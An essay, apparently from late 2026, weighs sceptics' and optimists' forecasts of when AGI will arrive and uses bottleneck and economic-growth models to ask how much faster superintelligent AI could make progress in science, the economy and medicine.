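In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the theorems and robot results of 2026. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous, so someone who expected AGI to come from reasoning models, which were then new, could have given the same answer as someone who thought the whole field was on the wrong path.

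Leading AI companies are mostly betting on more of the same kind of training, in the hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skill. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, objects that teaching models to use web browsers and Excel one skill at a time would make little sense if a humanlike learner were close. His objection is reasonable, but companies can already sell a model that uses Excel, so they would probably train one even if they expected a better learner soon. The robot results support the companies' approach, because Astra did well in Nvidia's test without fine-tuning on robot data.

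Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and programs. He told the Royal Society that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, according to R&D World (2026). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers some support for combining them. Their system, which has no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, which had scored 24.03% in the competition, it scored 31.53%.

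Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes an LLM write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33% with the standard one. The difference somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because the experimenters reran weak games with more reasoning and kept the better score. Marcus still seems to be right that symbolic tools help, but the LLM wrote the programs itself, and Astra now invents its own notation for these games without such a harness. LLMs may therefore learn to use symbolic methods without a separate design.

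LeCun and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want a more fundamental change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. These designs address the missing abilities most directly, but they have not yet produced anything as broadly capable as an LLM.

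### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Some predictions by sceptics are specific enough to check. Several come from Marcus's 2022 list of things he didn't expect AI to do by 2029.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Overtaken within about a year |
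| Marcus, 2022: AI will not turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Overtaken; Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Marcus, 2022: AI will not reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear; Fable 5.2 wrote a working operating system, but working code can contain bugs |
| Marcus, 2022: AI will not work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Still stands |
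| Marcus: GPT-5 will disappoint | Largely right at its launch in 2025 |
| Patel, 2025: continual learning will take more than a few years | Still stands |
| ARC Prize, 2026: AI will keep needing more moves than people to learn a game | Overtaken within six months |

Sceptics' predictions that AI would fail at particular thinking tasks have a poor record, but their predictions about physical work and learning over long periods have been more accurate. Marcus's broader claim that scaling would not solve the core problems is harder to judge, because the models that exceeded his predictions combined scale with new training methods and tools.

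Optimists have made mistakes too. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, there is little sign of that in the benchmarks. He also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected, and the simulations suggest he was at least partly right.

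### Whether one gap could keep AGI distant

If AGI has to do everything a typical person can do, a single missing ability is enough to prevent it. Better software around a model can supply a missing ability in weeks, and more training can supply one in months if developers can build suitable practice. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on robot tasks that need precision between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. A long period without progress is therefore weak evidence that an ability is far away.

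Some gaps may need a new idea, and nobody can say when that will come. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years and have found only partial solutions. Even a good solution might not transform AI immediately. Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects that the first 1,000 AI consultants able to learn on the job would each discover a great deal, while the next 1,000 would add less.

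The chance of closing all these gaps also depends on how many separate discoveries they require. Suppose each of the five abilities has a 70% chance of reaching the human level within five years. The chance of getting all five is only 17% if they depend on five unrelated discoveries, but 70% if one discovery would supply them all. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A system that learned properly from its mistakes should also get better at recognising when it is likely to be wrong, and at choosing questions once it had seen which ones proved useful, but it would still need a robot hand that can pick up a plate.

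## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Many people have forecast when AGI will arrive, although nobody can predict when a new idea will come. As of December 2026, the forecasts ranged from 2027 to beyond 2050.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). CNA reports that in September Legg was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and Digg reports that in late November he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

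The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute gave the panel a strict milestone, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available AI must beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human work.

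Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff about a Nobel-level discovery by AI, and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In early 2026, the community forecast for "strong AGI" on the forecasting website Metaculus was about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

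| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the mental tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
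| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | "Strong AGI", including robotics | About November 2033 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The conditions attached to these forecasts make the dates look earlier than they would in ordinary forecasts. The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and an even chance that it will arrive by 2050 if it does. Together, these imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. For the AI Futures Project, if there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that ruled the milestone out, a 50% forecast would become 35%.

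### Definitions, dates and real disagreement

The effect of definitions is clearest when one person forecasts two milestones. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI, which could do things like invent scientific theories, three to six years after that. The gap is wider for the AI researcher Ege Erdil. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

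The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, notes that experts' median date is more than seventy years later when surveys ask about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the dates were 2138 for occupations and 2061 for tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The experts surveyed can't have had a settled view of the date, and any single number from such a survey deserves little trust.

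The panel's question asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than the one they expect for AGI itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe earlier trouble with this kind of question, when the institute had to correct a report that misread panelists' predictions of one another's views.

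Forecasts also depend on when they are made. Marcus (2026) points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later said 2030, plus or minus a year. By October his forecast was 2028 or 2029, so the middle of his range had moved four to five years earlier in nine months. Some of that shift may be a change of definition, since in January he also required physical skill at the level of elite athletes.

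The panel answered before AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. But if its experts had since changed their forecasts by as much as Hassabis changed his, their median would still be around 2045, about 16 years after his date. Different definitions probably don't explain most of the remaining gap. A system with every human cognitive ability would pass the panel's test of skill, and cutting its cost, selling it and persuading the panel would more likely take years than decades. By these rough estimates, the polling date accounts for about a fifth of the gap between Hassabis and the experts, and real disagreement accounts for perhaps half or more.

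Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition and date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives a probability of more than 50% to the same intelligence explosion that Erdil gives 20%. A single piece of evidence four times as likely to appear if the explosion is coming as if it is not would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. Marcus, who says he shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, expects no AGI this decade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts, across all the questions the institute asked its panel in 2025, to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

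### Shorter, longer and shorter again

Forecasts of AGI's arrival moved to earlier dates in early 2025 because OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, were much better than previous models at mathematics and code. In January, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AI 2027*, published in April, described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027.

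By the end of the year, many forecasters expected AGI later than they had before. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said people had realised how uneven AI's performance was and how much inertia the real world has. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. The METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down and the disappointing launch of GPT-5 also suggested that AGI was further off.

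The change was smaller than it looked, because *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely outcome, which came earlier than their median, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next three years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

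In 2026 AI agents became far more useful, and forecasters again moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, attributes the return to earlier dates to rapid progress at Anthropic. It tracked named forecasters over time, which is more informative than tracking a panel's median because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) explains, an aggregate can move just because different people answered.

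A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, shows how such a date comes about. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, then

months = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

The model subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If today's speed-up were 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be only two years later, in spring 2030. The doubling time matters at least as much, and it rests partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity.

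The largest recent jump in forecasts came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share was under half, the figure falls below about 1.4 and the case for 2027 weakens. But one of Lifland and colleagues' methods extends the recent pace in a straight line, without further acceleration, and still reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

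Todd has a good explanation for why forecasts swing so much. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many people, including Todd, assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. A little evidence for either trend can then move a distant forecast date by years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI researchers have predicted advances both much too early and much too late. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, hoped for a "significant advance" in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem prediction arguably took 68. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty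 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Simon was optimistic because he and Newell had helped write a program that proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on logic, and he expected other abilities to follow. Anyone who now infers from an AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis that AI will be able to do all office work is making a similar leap, though today's system can already do some of that work.

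For the past two years, most errors have been on the slow side.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
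| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: the best 80% time horizon reaches 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Murphy and colleagues' panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This has already happened, which is consistent with the forecast, but few of the panelists can have expected it within about a year. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

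Other forecasts have been more accurate. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their predictions roughly accurate overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the math benchmark FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

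This pattern is a good reason to expect the panel's forecast of 2050 to be too late, but it doesn't show by how much. The recent misses are not independent, because faster progress in general would produce nearly all of them. They also mainly concern tests and sales, while the panel's milestone depends on the office job that is hardest to automate.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps the leaders of AI companies raise money and hire. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A forecast from someone with an incentive to exaggerate can still be useful if its usual error is known. Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something would happen in six months,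 it tended to take six to 18. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from late 2028 to 2035. This adjustment is based on short forecasts and might fail for longer ones, but it is better than accepting his forecast unchanged or ignoring it.

Legg, by contrast, has hardly changed his forecast. He was already giving even odds for 2028 when most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). He can't have chosen that date to please current investors, and the forecast looks much more plausible now than it did then.

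Anthropic's staff chose to work at a company founded on the belief that powerful AI is coming. That selection alone could explain the gap between the public's 39% and the staff's 91% if believers were about 16 times as likely as other people to join and stay. That ratio is large but not absurd for a company that employs so few people. The staff's answers should therefore count as a handful of opinions rather than 1,334. Many of them also have a stake in the company's success.

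IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that Anthropic staff often get to try unreleased models. Yet TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group think it can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a professional would, but nine in ten staff expect it to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If access to unreleased models explained this gap, we would expect the groups to disagree more about the present. Staff might still have learned something from watching several models improve in a row, which would affect only their view of the future. The best use of inside knowledge is to let outsiders measure it, as METR did, because a measurement is less affected by what staff hope.

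Familiarity with AI also explains part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect that by 2030 it will manage at least seven of eight listed tasks, which range from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The figure is 28% for people who have never used it and 96% for Anthropic's staff.

Critics have reputations to defend too. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy." A critic who has said for years that LLMs are a dead end would find it embarrassing to announce that AGI is near, so another statement that it is far away is weak evidence. Marcus's specific predictions about kitchens and reliability are more useful because anyone can check them.

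Forecasters also influence one another. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes the people who promote short timelines as an insular subculture "saying increasingly small numbers to each other". The worry is reasonable, because forecasters who read the same blogs do not reach their estimates independently. But the group lengthened its forecasts in 2025, so its members do not always push one another toward shorter timelines.

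Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interests or earlier views deserve the most weight. Patel still thinks that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking for himself, and he wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research, which is unlikely to help OpenAI's sales. Both men have biases, since Patel's podcast depends on interest in AI and Christiano has worked on its dangers for years. Their forecasts are still better evidence than a chief executive's, because people in their positions would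 be less likely to say such things if they didn't believe them.

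## Why more intelligence does not speed up everything

Even if Patel is right that superintelligence will exist by 2030, it might not quickly solve the problems people hope it will. How much a very capable AI could speed up a solution depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of good thinking.

The best-known optimistic account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

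Amodei borrows an idea from economics, where the value of one more worker or machine depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks we should ask in the same way how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and he lists five things that limit the benefit:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
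- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, sometimes for good reasons.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time. AI might help build a bigger particle accelerator, for example, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Amodei therefore expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to restrict progress heavily at first and less later.

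A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for the five to ten years he describes. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. If AI speeds up part of a process and leaves the rest alone, then

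overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

where s is the share of the time that the affected part used to take, and k is how many times as fast AI makes it. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 20% of a process instantaneous and leaves 80% unchanged, the whole process runs only 1.25 times as fast.

| Share of the process AI speeds up | That part runs 10 times as fast | That part becomes instantaneous |
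|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the first row, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people provides nearly as much benefit as an infinitely fast one, which supports Amodei's claim about diminishing returns. In the last row, the infinitely fast AI provides much more benefit.

The formula assumes that the slow steps stay as they are, but a clever enough system might change them. Suppose scientists developing a new coating for ships spend 20 days thinking and then run four 20-day durability tests one after another, for a total of 100 days. Instant thinking would cut the total to 80 days. If AI also chose the tests so well that two were enough, the total would be 40 days. If those two could run at the same time, the work would take 20 days, a fivefold speedup, even though each test would still take 20 days.

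Better choices could also reduce failures. If one coating in ten used to succeed, the laboratory needed about 1,000 days of work per success. If half of the coatings the AI chooses succeed and each takes 20 days, the laboratory needs 40 days per success, a 25-fold improvement.

These gains are not guaranteed, because tests can run side by side only if none depends on another's result, and choosing better coatings may require data that nobody has. But the example shows why 1.25 is a poor estimate of what AI could do in the long run. It also lends some support to the LessWrong objection, because a much smarter AI might find a redesign that a slightly smarter one would miss.

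### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals had become brittle in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it. Jones calls such parts weak links. The average desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

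Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula. If AI became infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on that work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Unlimited free architectural drawings don't help a builder lay more bricks, so σ is low for drawings and bricklaying. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and we get the bottleneck formula for an instantaneous step, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

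Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so with σ at one half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at a third of GDP. AGI would provide roughly this kind of work under definitions that leave out physical tasks.

| σ | Rise in GDP from infinitely productive cognitive work |
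|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's preferred value) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

The result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly for an economy with AGI. The calculation also leaves out what the replaced office workers might produce in other jobs. If their move raised the output of the remaining work by 20%, the 19% gain would become 43%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being useful before then.

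Even a few tasks left to humans can greatly limit growth. If AI and robots became infinitely productive at 95% of the work, output would rise 3.6-fold, according to the formula with σ at 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes it as distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

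Coey (2026) makes a good objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve machines in general, but real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. If plumbers became the scarcest workers, a robot plumber would be very valuable. Coey adds that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that companies can expand by buying chips. He admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building them into a model.

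Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does. US growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. That record is a good reason to doubt the 30% forecast, but none of those technologies could do research on its own replacement.

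### AI as a normal technology

The calculations so far assume that people use AI as soon as it works. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider AI a normal technology, as electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

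*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing products from them, a person or company deciding to adopt a product, and the product spreading through society. Narayanan's slides for the paper illustrate these stages with LLMs, which led to code editors that some people now use to make simple apps. Software made for each individual user might come later. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee equal progress at the next.

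Self-driving cars show how slow the product stage can be. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, surpassed human players within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but companies had to complete each round of driving safely before they could attempt a larger one, and this took more than two decades.

Electricity shows how slow diffusion can be. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The benefits came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the gains were still hard to see in productivity statistics. Redesigning the slow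 steps made the imaginary laboratory much faster, but that redesign can take a long time.

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made them quick. Competition can also cancel out the gains. For example, if AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the judge has more to read.

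The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. An LLM is so general that people can use it without waiting for their employer to buy and install a special system. In one survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learned rather than a limit set by the world.

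Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures show how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. They are right to distinguish access from use. But use of reasoning models rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier very quickly. Their figures also predate the agents that became useful in late 2025.

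The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce AI capable enough to overcome most of the barriers, partly by helping officials cut red tape. The group also points out that AI companies adopt their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere need not delay AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside the AI, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Both sides could be partly right if AI research moves very fast while airlines and city councils change at their usual speed.

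### What the economy shows so far

AI affects the economy through the money companies spend on building it and through the work it does. So far the spending is easier to see. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

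The effect is small because most of the money buys imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US GDP. If a shop pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, GDP rises by roughly $500. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that economists' estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from 92% to about zero. Disagreement over how to treat imports helps explain that range. Furman cautions that he used only one model. His figures are also a poor guide to how useful AI is, because building the same data centres would have raised GDP by about as much even if nobody had found a use for them.

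Productivity, or output for a given amount of work and equipment, is a better measure of usefulness. In May 2024, before the first reasoning models, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher by theirs.

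Newer evidence has not settled whether AI is raising productivity growth. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks the doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 marks the start of a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Furman, writing in November 2026, sees some signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

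Brynjolfsson's argument relies on the productivity J-curve, which Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, also discusses. A company that adopts a new technology first has to retrain people and reorganise their work. Official statistics mostly don't count that effort as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. The idea is plausible and fits the history of electricity, but its supporters can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure unless they say when the rise should come. Brynjolfsson did say when, and the evidence from 2026 supports him weakly at best.

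Investors are betting on much larger gains. The five biggest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that spending on this scale is consistent with a possible boom in which productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

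A study listed in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, found that the price of "intelligence" from LLMs fell roughly a thousandfold. This has had only a small effect on the whole economy, which could be because other things are the bottleneck or because the models are not yet good enough at most jobs.

### Small effects as evidence about AGI

Small effects on GDP today are only weak evidence that AGI is several years away. Most firms barely use the AI systems that already exist, so we would expect small effects even if AGI were only two years away. Suppose the chance of seeing them is 95% if AGI is distant and 80% if it is near. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which would lower a 20% probability that AGI is near to about 17%.

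GDP is also a poor measure of some of these abilities. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to it. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more than any effect of AI on growth.

The small effects are stronger evidence against the claim that AGI is already here, if AGI means a system that can learn and do any office job. Such a system could learn a company's existing way of working, as a new employee does, so the employer would not have to rebuild a factory to use it. If it also cost less than a salary, companies would have a strong reason to use it widely within a few years. The comparison with electricity therefore becomes weaker as AI becomes more able to learn a job the way a person does.

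### Three questions for any field

Anyone who hears that AGI will solve a problem can start by asking what is scarce, what AI can check quickly, and who must agree. The first answer shows how much of the delay comes from a lack of ideas, the second shows whether AI can improve by trial and error, and the third shows how long a good solution might wait before anyone uses it.

| Goal | What is scarce | What AI can check quickly | Who must agree |
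|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Ideas | Every step, using a language such as Lean | Almost nobody |
| Choose between theories of particle physics | Accelerator data | The mathematics, but not which theory is true | Governments that would pay for a new accelerator |
| Modernise air traffic control | Chances to replace a system that can't stop running | Simulations, but not years of safe operation | Regulators, airlines and controllers |

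The answers to all three questions are favourable for mathematics, which helps explain why it changed so much in 2026. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades, so a cleverer design alone would probably not fix it.

The same questions also apply to the process as AI might redesign it. AI could design a better accelerator that makes data less scarce and that a government is willing to fund, but physicists would still have to wait for someone to build it.

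## What AI could do for medicine

Medicine also involves a lot of waiting, since a drug meant to slow a disease over five years can take five years to test. Amodei still thinks biology is the field where scientific progress could most directly improve people's lives. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' response to the essay, lists the advances he expects, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

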